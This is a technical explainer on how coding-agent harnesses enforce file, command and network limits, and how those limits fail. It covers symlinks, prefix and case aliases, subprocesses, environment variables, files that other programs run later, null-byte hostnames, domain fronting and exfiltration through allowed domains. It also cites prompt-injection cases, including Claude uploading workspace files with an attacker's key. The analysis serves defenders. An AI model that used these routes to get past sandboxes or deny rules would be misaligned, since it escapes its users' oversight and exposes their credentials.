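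A harness that checks every request can still compare paths incorrectly. The simplest error is to test only whether one path begins with the text of another. If the workspace is `/work/app`, this test accepts everything in `/work/app-backup`, because that path also begins with `/work/app`. A correct check compares whole path elements, so it treats `app` and `app-backup` as different folders.

MITRE's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) describes how Claude Code, before version 0.2.111, checked paths by prefix matching instead of comparing resolved paths, which allowed access outside the current folder. An attacker needed a suitably named folder, or a way to create one, and had to get untrusted text into the model's context. Kubernetes had also accepted a path because it began with the right text, but the danger there came from a symlink further along the path.

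The same error appeared in the Filesystem MCP server, one of the protocol's reference implementations, which gives an agent file tools and limits them to folders the user has chosen. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) explains that the server could allow access to unintended files if their path shared a prefix with an allowed folder.

The server also had a symlink flaw, CVE-2025-53109. OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass* (2025) describes how links within the allowed folders could lead to files outside them. According to Cymulate, the security company that found both flaws, a link could point anywhere on the disk and give an attacker full read and write access to critical files. Versions 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 fixed both flaws in July 2025.

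Flaws in an MCP server that handles files matter even to people whose harness checks paths well. Claude Code's file rules, for instance, apply to its built-in tools. A user can allow or deny an MCP server's tools by name, but the server has to enforce its own folder limits. One agent may therefore access the same disk through two path checks written by different developers.

Lee and colleagues found that A4 matched terminal commands against its rules even more loosely. The agent accepted any command that contained the text of an allowed command, whether or not the shell would run that part.

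Cursor asks for approval before an agent changes certain sensitive files, including `.cursor/mcp.json`, which contains settings for MCP servers. Up to version 1.6.23, its check for these file names was case-sensitive. Windows and macOS ignore letter case in file names by default, so an agent on either system could change a protected file without approval by capitalizing its name differently.

MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025) lists this flaw, CVE-2025-59944, as improper handling of case sensitivity. According to OpenCVE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent change the file, which could let the attacker run code on the machine. Lakera, which found the flaw, reports that Cursor 1.7 converts paths to a standard form and ignores letter case when comparing them.

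That didn't cover every equivalent spelling. A month later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64108* (2025) described how "various NTFS path quirks" could get around the same protections in Cursor versions up to 1.7.44. NTFS, the usual Windows file system, accepts some differently written paths as names for the same file. Cursor fixed this in version 2.0. Any list of protected names has this weakness, because the file system decides which spellings are equivalent and the harness's developers have to know all of its rules on every platform they support.

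A loose path comparison is dangerous in an allow list or a workspace boundary because it admits paths that should be excluded, while in a deny list it only blocks too much. A literal comparison is dangerous in a deny list because a blocked file can get through under an unfamiliar spelling, but in an allow list it usually causes only an unnecessary refusal. A harness that uses one comparison function for both kinds of list can therefore be too strict in one and too permissive in the other.

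### Who supplies the second name

The severity of these flaws depends heavily on how the alias gets onto the disk. Vulnerability records usually include a score out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which reflects what an attacker needs and how much damage an attack can do.

| Flaw | Source of the second name | Possible effect | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25724 | A symlink from a repository, the user or the agent | Reading a denied file | 2.3 (version 4) or 7.5 (version 3) |
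| Cursor, CVE-2025-59944 | The file system, which ignores letter case | Changing a protected settings file | 8.1 (version 3) |
| Cursor, CVE-2026-50549 | A symlink that the agent creates | Writing anywhere the user can write | 9.3 (version 4) |

Git, the usual system for sharing source code, stores symlinks along with ordinary files, so a repository can supply one. Someone who downloads a malicious project may get a link to a file outside it. The attacker has to guess the target's path, but many private keys and access tokens are in standard places. Lee and colleagues point out that the link can also come from a third-party module in a legitimate project, since the module's author controls its files.

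Reading the file puts its contents in the model's context, but the attacker still needs a way to get them off the machine, such as a web request that the agent can make without approval. In the 2025 survey, Lee and colleagues extracted files from anywhere on the disk in four of the eight agents without user approval.

Sometimes users create the symlink themselves. Developers use symlinks to share settings between projects or to keep large folders on another disk, and they may have forgotten about them by the time they write a deny rule. The agent may then read the protected file during an ordinary search, with no attacker involved. The official descriptions of both deny-rule flaws cover this accident as well as a planted link, because they require only that Claude Code had access to a symlink to the file.

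Ravia observes that an external attacker normally can't create symlinks on a victim's computer, but can use prompt injection to make an agent create them. The command seems harmless under a sandbox's rules because it only adds a small file to the workspace. The third Claude Code flaw also started this way.

A different spelling requires even less, because nobody has to create anything on the disk.

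These differences explain much of the gap between 2.3 and 9.3. In MITRE's records, the score for the deny-rule flaw is based on particular conditions already being in place, passive user interaction and low damage. The score for the Cursor flaw is based on no special conditions, no user interaction and high damage. Rating the Cursor flaw as needing no interaction slightly overstates how easy the attack is, because the victim still has to give the agent a task that leads it to the planted text, though people routinely give coding agents such tasks.

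Severity scores can also vary for the same flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) lists the Claude Code flaw as low severity under version 4 of the scoring system and high under version 3. The low score makes sense for a developer whose denied file contains nothing important and whose agent can't send data anywhere, but less sense for someone who wrote the rule to protect a production password and lets the agent browse the web.

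CISA noted no known exploitation for either record when it appeared. The published evidence therefore shows what researchers could make these agents do, but gives little indication of how often attackers have tried.

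## Subprocesses, environment variables and files run later by other programs

Even if a harness resolves every path correctly and recognises every alias, the contents of a denied file can still reach the model. Suppose a rule stops the agent from reading `.env`, and the user asks the agent to run the project's tests. The harness allows the test command, and the test program opens `.env` because the application needs its settings. If a test fails and prints those settings, any passwords among them end up in the model's context.

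A path-based limit can also fail without an alias, when a program that the rule doesn't govern reads or writes the file. That program may be a subprocess that runs at once, or an application that runs a file days after the agent wrote it. An alias causes the harness to misidentify the requested file, but here the harness interprets the request correctly and never receives the path that the other program uses, so better path resolution can't help. Environment variables can also change which files a command uses without changing the text that the harness approved.

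### A rule on a tool does not bind a script

When an agent uses the harness's reading tool, the harness opens the file itself and can check the path first. If the agent runs a command instead, the harness passes the text to a shell, which starts a program that opens files directly through the operating system, bypassing the harness's rules.

The harness can look for file names in a command before running it, but a name may not appear there, because a program can build a path from parts, take it from a settings file or go through everything in a folder. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's deny rules for files apply to its own file tools, to shell commands it recognises, such as `cat` and `head`, and to files that a command redirects its input from or output to. They don't cover scripts that open files themselves or folder searches that never name the file.

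This coverage has grown over time. The developer Pete Freitag found that in version 1.0.85, an ordinary read-only command would display a denied file without a prompt. When he tried again in version 2.0.22, Claude Code detected the file in the command and prompted him. It did not check redirected input until version 2.1.257. Each addition closes a route, but a list of commands can't include a script the agent hasn't written yet.

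The operating system has to enforce a limit for it to bind subprocesses. On macOS, Seatbelt refuses any operation that a program's profile doesn't allow. On Linux, agents commonly use bubblewrap, which starts a program in a private view of the folder tree, much as a container does. Both kinds of limit also apply to every program that the sandboxed program starts. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have such sandboxes, but they differ in when the sandbox is on and what stays outside it.

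In Claude Code, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and it doesn't run on native Windows. Once it is on, Claude Code adds the user's deny rules to the sandbox's configuration, so rules that covered only tools and recognised commands also cover scripts. However, Anthropic warns that a read restriction in the sandbox's own settings doesn't stop the built-in Read tool, which runs outside the sandbox. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session) also run outside it.

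Commands can also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and an allow rule that matches the command approves the retry without a prompt. A user who allowed a test command before turning on the sandbox may therefore have allowed it to run outside the sandbox. A stricter setting disables these retries.

Codex uses its sandbox in its default permissions mode. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Git, package managers and test runners inherit the sandbox's boundaries when Codex starts them. Codex refuses to run a command if macOS can't enforce the chosen policy, and it refuses policies that its Linux and Windows sandboxes don't support. According to OpenAI, separate controls apply to MCP servers, app connectors and commands the user has allowed outside the sandbox.

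Cursor's sandbox coverage depends on the run mode. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a recommended mode that sandboxes shell commands when it can and sends other calls to a classifier, a model that judges whether they should run. Another mode makes the sandbox optional, and the mode that runs everything without asking has no sandbox. On macOS, the sandbox limits the "full subprocess tree".

Cursor's nearest equivalent to a deny rule is `.cursorignore`, a file that lists what the agent should not read. Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still be able to read the listed files. In *Documentation feedback*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a Cursor employee clarified that the sandbox does apply the list, but only to commands that run inside it.

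| Rule | Built-in file tools | Command in the sandbox | Command outside the sandbox | MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, deny rule for reading | covered | covered | recognised commands only | not covered |
| Codex, deny entry in a permission profile | covered | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Cursor, `.cursorignore` | covered | covered in Git repositories | not covered | not covered |

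By default, a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold credentials, so a private file needs its own rule. Cursor also lets the agent read files outside the workspace without approval, but since version 3.23, released in October 2026, users can choose a mode that requires approval.

### Rules that changed on the way to the sandbox

Before a sandbox can enforce a deny rule, the harness has to translate the rule into a form the operating system accepts, and the translation can lose part of the rule. For example, a user might deny every file whose name ends in `.env`. Bubblewrap hides a file by mounting something else over it, so it needs the file's actual path. The harness therefore has to find all the matching files before the command starts.

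The developer impactaky reported in *A Deny Read Bug in Claude Code's Bubblewrap Sandbox* that, under certain conditions, shell commands in Claude Code's Linux version could read files covered by deny rules with wildcards. Anthropic's example of how to exclude sensitive files included such rules. The Read tool has a separate check, so someone who tested a rule by asking Claude to read the file would probably have concluded that the rule worked. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.40.

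In *.cursorignore sandbox behavior seems to depend on workspace being a Git repository*, a user reported that Cursor's sandbox didn't apply the .cursorignore list if the workspace wasn't a Git repository, so sandboxed commands could read the files on it. Cursor confirmed this and called it expected behaviour. It explained that without a repository to limit the search for matching files, the sandbox might have to search something as large as a home folder. It suggested turning the workspace into a Git repository. The user accepted the reason but objected that the sandbox gave no warning, and argued that it should refuse to start, with a clear error, if it can't apply the list.

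It is less clear how much time these searches take. In *Documentation feedback*, the user at first blamed a single wildcard for delays of several minutes before even a trivial command in a large repository. Cursor couldn't reproduce the effect, and the user's later tests on an artificial project showed no clear connection between the wildcard and the delays.

On Linux and Windows, Codex lets users limit how many folders deep it searches for files that match a deny pattern. A matching file below that depth presumably stays readable. Cursor has a similar problem with allow rules. If a user permits reading `~/notes/*.md`, the file tools can open only the matching files, but sandboxed commands can read the whole `notes` folder because they can't match patterns.

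macOS has had a translation error too: Sood, in *Claude Code Sandbox Escape on macOS*, describes a mismatch between Claude Code's intended limits and the policy it generated, which Anthropic rated as high severity in July 2026.

### The same command with different variables

An environment variable is a named piece of text that a program inherits from whatever started it. Commands can use variables in paths, and many programs read them to find their settings. The same command can therefore affect different files depending on the values of these variables.

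The variable `TMPDIR`, for example, holds the location of the folder for temporary files. Claude Code normally gives sandboxed commands their own temporary folder, while unsandboxed commands inherit the user's, so `$TMPDIR/result` refers to a different file in each case. Usually this only means that one command can't find a file that another wrote, and Anthropic advises passing such files through the workspace. In Codex, `TMPDIR` can help set the limit itself, because the `:tmpdir` entry in a permission profile covers whatever folder the variable points to.

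Claude Code usually keeps a user's settings in `~/.claude`, but the environment variable `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` can name another folder. A sandbox that protected only the usual folder would then leave the settings in use unprotected. Anthropic's sandbox blocks writes to most of whichever folder the variable names.

The `PATH` environment variable lists the folders the system searches when a command gives only a program's name. A rule that allows `npm` therefore allows whichever program named `npm` the system finds first in those folders. In its standard manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running a command that sets `PATH`, even if the rest of the command only reads files.

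A command can set an environment variable before naming its program. Claude Code's deny rules match the command whichever variable it sets, but its allow rules match only if the variable is on a list that Anthropic considers safe. As with symlinks, an unfamiliar variable can only make the result stricter. Such a command also loses the automatic approval that sandboxed commands can otherwise get.

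Environment variables can also come from a project's Claude Code settings. If the user moves a session to another project, Claude Code applies the new project's values on top of the old ones, which stay in effect. The same command in the same folder can therefore run with different variables, depending on which projects the session has been in.

An environment variable can also hold the secret itself, such as an access token. A path rule can't protect it, because there is no file to block. Claude Code can remove chosen variables before it runs a sandboxed command, but it has no built-in list of credentials, so the user has to name each one.

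### Writing a file for another program to run

Development tools take many of their instructions from the project folder. An editor may run tasks listed there when a user opens the folder, and Git settings can name helper programs for Git to start. If an agent writes these tasks or settings, a program outside the sandbox may later act on them with the user's full access. Neither the agent nor the other program has broken its own rules, because the agent wrote only where it was allowed to and the other program did its normal job.

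In July 2026, the security company Pillar Security published seven reports on escapes from agents' sandboxes. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises the findings, which concern Cursor, Codex, Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI and Google's code editor Antigravity.

| Product | What happened outside the agent's limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python extension ran an interpreter that the agent had changed | Fixed, with an advisory |
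| Cursor | A Git extension ran a helper named in Git settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Cursor ran hooks from a settings file in the workspace | Fixed in version 3.0.0, CVE-2026-48124 |
| Antigravity | The editor ran a task that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |
| Codex | A Git command on the list of safe commands had harmful side effects | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
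| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service did work that the agent could not do itself | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox had left open ran code | Google accepted the report but lowered its rating |

Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. That description is somewhat too broad. It fits the three Cursor-only flaws and the Antigravity task flaw well. In the Docker case, the agent could contact a privileged service directly, so the service was a confused deputy and the agent didn't need to leave a file for another program to use later. The remaining Antigravity flaw came from a sandbox profile that allowed everything its developers had not thought to block. The Codex flaw arose because the harness trusted a command by name without considering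 its arguments, though Git's settings also played a part.

The vendors differed in how seriously they treated the reports. OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty, and Cursor fixed its flaws. Google praised the quality of both Antigravity reports but lowered their ratings because it considered the attacks difficult. An attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing malicious instructions for the agent. Pillar's table lists no fix for either Antigravity flaw.

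The condition that a user must first trust the project gives less protection than it seems to, because a prompt injection can also come from outside while the agent works on a project the user has good reason to trust. Google is right that the condition helps with repositories from strangers, since a careful user might refuse to trust one.

The usual defence is to make certain files read-only, even inside a writable workspace. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that by default Codex protects everything in `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. Claude Code's sandbox protects its own settings, the folders where editors keep tasks, shell startup files and the parts of `.git` that can make Git run other programs. It leaves the rest of `.git` writable so that the agent can commit, which Codex's broader protection prevents inside the sandbox. Cursor's protected files include `.git/config`, `.git/hooks`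 and `.vscode`.

These lists are also path-based limits, so an alias can defeat them. One of the Cursor flaws arose because the protection looked for a folder named `.git`, but Git also accepts repositories with other names. Commey, who includes handoffs among the attacks on his own prototype, notes that Git recognises a repository by its contents and that editors find Python environments the same way. His rules therefore protect the files that make a folder executable, whatever the folder's name.

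Anthropic and OpenAI have adapted their lists to such cases. Claude Code's sandbox also blocks files that would turn the workspace itself into a repository. If a symlink appears in place of a protected settings file, the sandbox blocks writes to the link's target as well. In some projects, `.git` is a small file that gives the location of the actual Git folder, and Codex protects both.

Some gaps remain. The code editor Zed protects a repository's `.git` folder but warns that an agent can still create Git settings elsewhere in the project. Git may act on those settings when the user runs it in an ordinary terminal. Some terminals run Git every time they display a prompt, so this can happen without the user typing a Git command. Zed suggests using a prompt that doesn't run programs chosen by the repository and reviewing the agent's changes before each commit.

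Stricter protection also interferes with normal work. In Claude Code's sandbox, merging or switching branches can fail if Git needs to replace a protected file. The user then has to run the command themselves or let Claude retry it outside the sandbox, where the protection no longer applies.

No list of special files can cover every handoff, because coding agents mainly produce code for someone to run. OpenAI therefore tells users to treat changes to scripts, build steps and package manager hooks as sensitive. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions and recording which files the agent wrote. Pillar sells a product that monitors handoffs, so it has an interest in the second recommendation. Both recommendations still address a real gap, because a sandbox that ends with the agent's command can't control a build that the user starts the next morning.

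### Is a deny rule a security boundary?

Vendors and users disagree about whether a deny rule is meant to guard against accidents or to be a security boundary that holds even if the agent tries to get past it.

A good technical argument for the more modest view is that a harness that sees only a command's text can't know which files an arbitrary program will open. It can reliably check its own tools and make a reasonable attempt at checking familiar commands, which stops an agent from opening a password file during an ordinary search. Extending the ban to every subprocess could also break legitimate work, such as the tests that need `.env`. Anthropic takes this view of rules that deny shell commands, saying that such a rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces but "isn't a security boundary around the program". It directs users to the sandbox for enforcement that doesn't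 depend on the command's text.

Those who want a boundary argue that if a rule is meant to keep a password from the model, it makes no difference whether the Read tool or a Python script opens the file. They add that a guard against accidents fails in the cases that worry users most, such as a prompt injection or an agent that tries a script after a refusal. The developer who found the Linux wildcard bug argues that Claude Code's deny rules are reliable only with the sandbox on.

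For some organisations this decides whether they can use a product. In *Excluding files from AI*, Kellermann asked Cursor whether its promise of a "best effort" to exclude listed files meant there was no guarantee, which he wrote would be a "deal-breaker" for his company. Cursor confirmed that there was no guarantee.

Anthropic's conduct partly supports the stricter view. The symlink flaws in Claude Code's deny rules received CVE numbers and fixes, which would be odd if the rules were only a convenience. But Anthropic documents the gap for scripts as a limitation. It seems to treat the rules as a boundary for its file tools and as something weaker for everything else. That position is coherent as long as users know about it.

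Anthropic's page on permissions begins by saying that users can specify "exactly what the agent is allowed to do and what it can't". The warning about scripts comes much further down, so what users understand about the limits depends on which part they read. The page also says that users can install a plugin, called a mod, that runs its own code inside Claude Code. On an individual account without administrator settings, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block.

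A University of Vermont guide blurs this distinction when it calls a deny rule set by an administrator "absolute" and recommends it for paths "Claude should never touch". Users can't override the rule, but on its own it doesn't stop every script from accessing those paths. The guide's own table lists the sandbox as the control for shell commands and their child processes, and adds that users can widen what the sandbox lets them read. Anthropic offers a further setting that prevents users from doing so.

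The claims about sandboxes have varied too. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which announced the Claude Code sandbox, said that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". That was too strong, because other programs can later run files that the agent wrote in the workspace. The current documentation more accurately calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary". OpenAI tells Codex users that they are trusting "enforced limits". Codex comes closest to justifying such language, because its sandbox is on by default and it refuses to run commands under a policy it can't enforce, but those limits don't extend to MCP servers or to programs that later run the agent's files.

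Cursor's advice has been the least consistent. In *.cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions*, a Cursor reply called the terminal gap a "known limitation" and told the user to keep the "Ask Every Time" setting on so that every command would need approval. In *Security/Privacy issue*, a nearly identical reply said to keep the setting off for the same purpose. The second reply was probably a mistake, but a user who followed it could have turned off command approval. Cursor deprecated the setting in May 2026.

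The modest view is correct for a rule without a sandbox behind it. With a working sandbox, the same rule becomes a boundary for shell commands, subject to the exceptions above. But a Claude Code user writes the same line in both cases, so the line doesn't show which one applies. The forum user proposed that Cursor should refuse to start rather than quietly drop a rule. That would solve this problem, and Codex already works in much the same way. Claude Code has a similar setting, but it is off by default, so if the sandbox can't start, commands run without it. Turning the setting on for everyone who enables the sandbox would keep Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where a prominent warning about uncovered deny rules may be more practical.

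## URL rules, redirects and allowed domains

To keep private data from leaving the machine, sandboxes for agents usually limit network access as well as disk access, with a list of domains that commands may contact. Claude Code's list starts empty. According to Anthropic, the harness asks the user when a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, Claude instead lists the hosts that the command needs, and a classifier reviews them along with the command.

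A rule that approves a domain or URL has the same weakness as one that approves a path, because both approve a name. Other software later uses the domain or URL to connect to a particular server, which determines what happens to the request.

### One address, many spellings

In the URL `http://docs.example.com:80/guide/start`, the scheme `http` sets the protocol, and the host `docs.example.com` identifies the server. The port, `80`, directs the request to one of the services on that server, and the path `/guide/start` identifies the resource. Many network rules cover only the host, but the other parts matter too. IETF (2005), the body that sets technical standards for the internet, described a frequent abuse in which a URL with port 25, the port for email, caused a program to send an unintended message.

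That warning is in RFC 3986, the standard for the syntax of web addresses. It also describes normalisation, which means rewriting equivalent addresses in one standard form before comparing them. For example, `HTTP://Docs.Example.com:80/guide/old/../%73tart` is equivalent to `http://docs.example.com/guide/start`.

| Part of the longer address | Standard form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `HTTP://Docs.Example.com` | `http://docs.example.com` | Letter case has no meaning in a scheme or host |
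| `:80` | nothing | Port 80 is the default for `http` |
| `/guide/old/../` | `/guide/` | Two dots cancel the segment before them |
| `%73tart` | `start` | `%73` is another way to write the letter s |

A rule that compares the raw text treats these as two addresses. The standard calls such extra spellings "URI aliases" and identifies them as a cause of false negatives, in which a program takes two equivalent addresses for different ones. A false negative in a browser's cache causes an unnecessary download, while one in a deny rule lets through a request that the rule was meant to block.

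A `..` segment is easier to resolve in a URL than in a file path, because a client can process it as text without checking for symlinks. URL paths are case-sensitive by default, so `/Guide` and `/guide` are different addresses, but a server that keeps its pages on a case-insensitive disk may return the same file for both.

A program has to split a URL into parts before decoding its percent-encoded characters, because a decoded slash could otherwise be mistaken for a divider between segments. It must not decode the same text twice, and it should run its security checks on the decoded text. Apache's developers needed a second fix in 2021 because of dots that had been encoded twice.

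Normalisation can't find every alias, because two domain names can lead to the same server without resembling each other. A client can also use a server's IP address in place of its domain name, and some systems accept several notations for that address. The IETF advises programs that filter by IP address to convert each address to a number first, instead of checking the start or end of its text.

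A domain can also change hands. The IETF notes that this may happen for reasons a URL's author didn't anticipate, and that the same URL may later return different information. An allow rule for a domain therefore permits requests to whoever controls that domain at the time, much as a rule for `.env` covers whatever file is at that path.

### When the filter and the system read a hostname differently

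Claude Code's network sandbox sends outgoing traffic through a proxy on the user's machine that compares each requested host with the allowed domains. A user can write a wildcard rule such as `*.google.com` to allow any host under that domain. The proxy applied such a rule by checking whether the requested name ended in `.google.com`.

The security researcher Aonan Guan found that the proxy accepted hostnames containing a null byte, a character with the value zero. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports his explanation that the proxy checked the whole hostname, which ended in an approved domain. The operating system treated the null byte as the end of the hostname, so it connected to the host named before that point. Code in the sandbox could use this to reach a server the user had not allowed.

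Each component followed its own conventions for text, and a mismatch between those conventions caused the flaw. The sandboxes that Garfinkel described had the same problem with files. The flaw also resembles the prefix errors in file rules. A careless check tests only the general part of a name, which comes at the start of a path and at the end of a domain name.

In 2005 the IETF recommended that programs reject null bytes in URLs unless they expect them. That advice may not have reached the developers of this proxy, because the hostname came through SOCKS5, a protocol for relaying connections, and wasn't part of a URL. Penligent's *Claude Code Sandbox Bypass, When Agent Egress Becomes the Exfil Path* places the flaw in a long history of components interpreting the same input differently, including URL parsers, web firewalls and the systems that look up domain names.

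With the fix, the proxy validates the hostname and converts it to a standard form before comparing it with the rules. Penligent adds that a proxy should then connect to exactly the host it approved, without interpreting the name again. Container developers reached a similar conclusion when they replaced paths with file descriptors.

Guan and Anthropic disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Guan says it lasted from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own security team had found the flaw, published a fix in the sandbox's code library on 27 March and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan submitted his report on 3 April, and Anthropic marked it as a duplicate. The flaw lasted more than five months by either account.

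An attack needed a wildcard rule, some way to influence the code running in the sandbox, such as prompt injection, and data there worth stealing. Users who met these conditions had a reason to check whether any credentials had leaked, but Guan complained that Anthropic gave the flaw no CVE number and left it out of the release notes. Anthropic's dates explain why it called his report a duplicate, but not why it didn't tell users, especially as it had assigned CVE numbers to the symlink flaws in its deny rules.

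An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a CVE number, CVE-2025-66479. A setting meant to block all outgoing traffic instead allowed all of it until Anthropic fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025. The flaw is listed under the `sandbox-runtime` library, which Guan says most Claude Code users have never heard of, so even a careful user might not have connected the record with their own settings.

### Redirects

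A redirect is the closest thing on the web to a symlink. A server answers a request with another address, and the client usually then requests that address. If the harness checks only the URL in the tool call, the agent can reach an address that the harness never checked.

Redirects are harder to check in advance than symlinks. A harness can read a symlink's target from the disk before opening the file, but it has to send a request to find out where a URL redirects, and the server can redirect the next request somewhere else. The harness therefore has to check the destination at every redirect, as some credential brokers do.

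A proxy that handles all of a sandbox's traffic catches many redirects without special redirect rules, because a request to a new host needs a new connection, which also goes through the proxy. If the rules list only domains, the proxy won't catch a redirect to another page on an approved host. Link shorteners are a particular problem for rules that are applied only to the first URL, because almost all of their addresses redirect to other sites.

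RFC 3986 mentions redirects as a clue that two addresses are equivalent. If `/data` redirects to `/data/`, a web crawler will probably treat them as one page from then on. This is reasonable for a crawler because a wrong guess does little harm. If an access rule worked this way, an approved server could get any other address approved by redirecting to it.

With a redirect, the client sends the second request itself, so a proxy on the client's side can stop it. If the approved server instead contacts another server on the client's behalf, that second connection doesn't pass through the proxy.

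### What a domain filter can see

The cloud company Vercel offers a sandbox in which customers run code written by agents. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine, and its firewall runs outside the machine, where the code can't switch it off. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) explains how the firewall applies a list of allowed domains. Most web traffic is encrypted, but a client normally sends the name of the host it wants, called the Server Name Indication (SNI), unencrypted at the start of the connection. If the SNI matches the list, the firewall passes the connection through without decrypting it.

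A client names the website it wants when it opens an encrypted connection, and again inside the encrypted request. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that the two names can differ, a technique known as domain fronting. A domain rule, in Vercel's words, "constrains which hostname a connection negotiates", so the request may still reach a different site on the same server or delivery network. Many hosting providers reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't prevent them by default.

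Vercel recommends allowing specific hostnames whose servers host nothing else. Customers can also have the firewall decrypt traffic to a chosen domain and replace the hostname inside each request with the approved one. This closes the gap for that domain, but it means the firewall handles the decrypted contents of every request. Claude Code's built-in proxy also decides by the requested hostname without decrypting traffic, so it presumably has the same gap.

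Vercel's customers can allow ranges of IP addresses as well as domains, and the two kinds of rule work independently. If a customer allows a range, code in the sandbox can reach any server in it by IP address, even if the server's domain is not on the list. A Vercel policy that allows nothing blocks everything. Claude Code's users had wrongly expected the same of an empty list before CVE-2025-66479.

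In October 2026 the security startup AIR announced a way around the filter that used digital certificates rather than a misleading label. Programs exchange these files to prove their identity. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak data*, reports that code in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server. While handling it, that server would contact another one under the attacker's control, and the data would leave through that connection.

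The sandbox connected only to an approved server, so the firewall applied its rule correctly. That server was a confused deputy, because it used its own unrestricted network access on behalf of a client whose access was limited. Two months earlier, Tuttle's list of known ways out of a sandbox had included a similar one, turning a trusted package service into a relay.

Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, called the leak "very hard" to patch. He said Vercel had told AIR it needed time because it was unclear how a fix would work. Vercel had not commented when Smalley's article appeared. Hoffman's assessment is plausible, since Vercel can change its own firewall but not how other companies' servers process certificates. Whether the firewall's decryption option would stop the attack is unclear. The flaw seemed to have existed for a long time. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited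 it but couldn't rule that out.

### Files that left through Anthropic's own API

Claude Cowork originally ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only a short list of domains. The list included `api.anthropic.com`, which programs use to reach Anthropic's models and services, because Cowork couldn't work without it. Customers can also use that address to store files in their Anthropic accounts.

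In Anthropic's description of the flaw, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key, a secret string that identifies the account behind a request. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved domain, and the files ended up in the attacker's account.

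PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* disclosed this attack in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview. The security company's demonstration needed no human approval. It used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a separate test succeeded with Claude Opus 4.5, which was known to resist prompt injection better.

Anthropic calls the case a "risk we missed", which is generous, because Johann Rehberger had reported the same route out of Claude's chat product in October 2025. According to *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that this had been a mistake. The network setting he tested was called "Package managers only", but the first domain on its list was Anthropic's API. Users who relied on the name would not have expected the sandbox to allow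 uploads to a stranger's account.

Rehberger suggested restricting the sandbox to the logged-in user's account, and Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork does roughly that. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts requests to the API and passes only those with the session token that Anthropic issued to that machine. It also blocks request headers that would make the server fetch something itself. Anthropic put this check in the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

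### An alias, or a rule that grants too much?

The Cowork upload went to the server the rule named, under its usual name, and every component read that name the same way. Normalising the URL or resolving the hostname more carefully would not have prevented it. This suggests that the rule allowed too much. Anthropic reached the same conclusion and now regards an entry on the list of allowed domains as a "capability grant" covering every function the domain offers.

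Commey's distinction between names and objects still fits this case fairly well. The user cared about whose account received the files, and the URL doesn't contain that information. The same address leads to the user's own storage or a stranger's depending on the key, much as a relative path leads to different files from different folders. Anthropic's fix can also be read as adding the missing part of the name to the check.

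Still, the Cowork case involved one name that led to two resources, whereas an alias is a second name for one resource. Treating the case as an excessive grant is more useful because the remedies differ. Better hostname comparison repaired the null-byte flaw but would not have prevented the Cowork upload, and tying requests to a session token would not have corrected how the proxy read a null byte. AIR's finding is closer to the Cowork case, since the approved server could do something for the sandbox that whoever wrote the rule had not considered.

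Other common entries on these lists carry similar risks. Rehberger thought it quite possible that more domains in the package-manager setting allowed the same kind of leak. A package service can also have its own flaws. In a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, discussed in InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026), an agent escaped through a vulnerable package proxy on its sandbox's list. GitLab (2026) argues that these lists in effect allow more access as models get better at finding and combining flaws, and that whoever writes them should keep what an agent can reach to a minimum.

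Tuttle suggests letting a sandbox contact a package service only while it installs trusted components, and removing that access before the agent's own code runs. An agent that needs a new package halfway through its task would have to ask for access again.

Another way is to control the credential. Vercel's firewall can add the customer's API key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, replacing any key already there, so an upload with a stranger's key would go to the customer's own account. If the customer limits this setting to certain paths on a domain, requests to other paths still reach the domain unchanged, with whatever key the agent's code supplied. Customers may not expect this. To block those requests, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't match.

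## Approval prompts that name the link and not its target

When no rule settles whether an agent may do something, the harness usually asks the user. The prompt names a file or command, and if the user approves, a program acts on whatever that name resolves to. An alias can therefore defeat human approval just as it defeats a path comparison, because both check a name. The user can apply judgement that a path comparison can't, but only to what is on the screen.

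### One misleading file in six coding assistants

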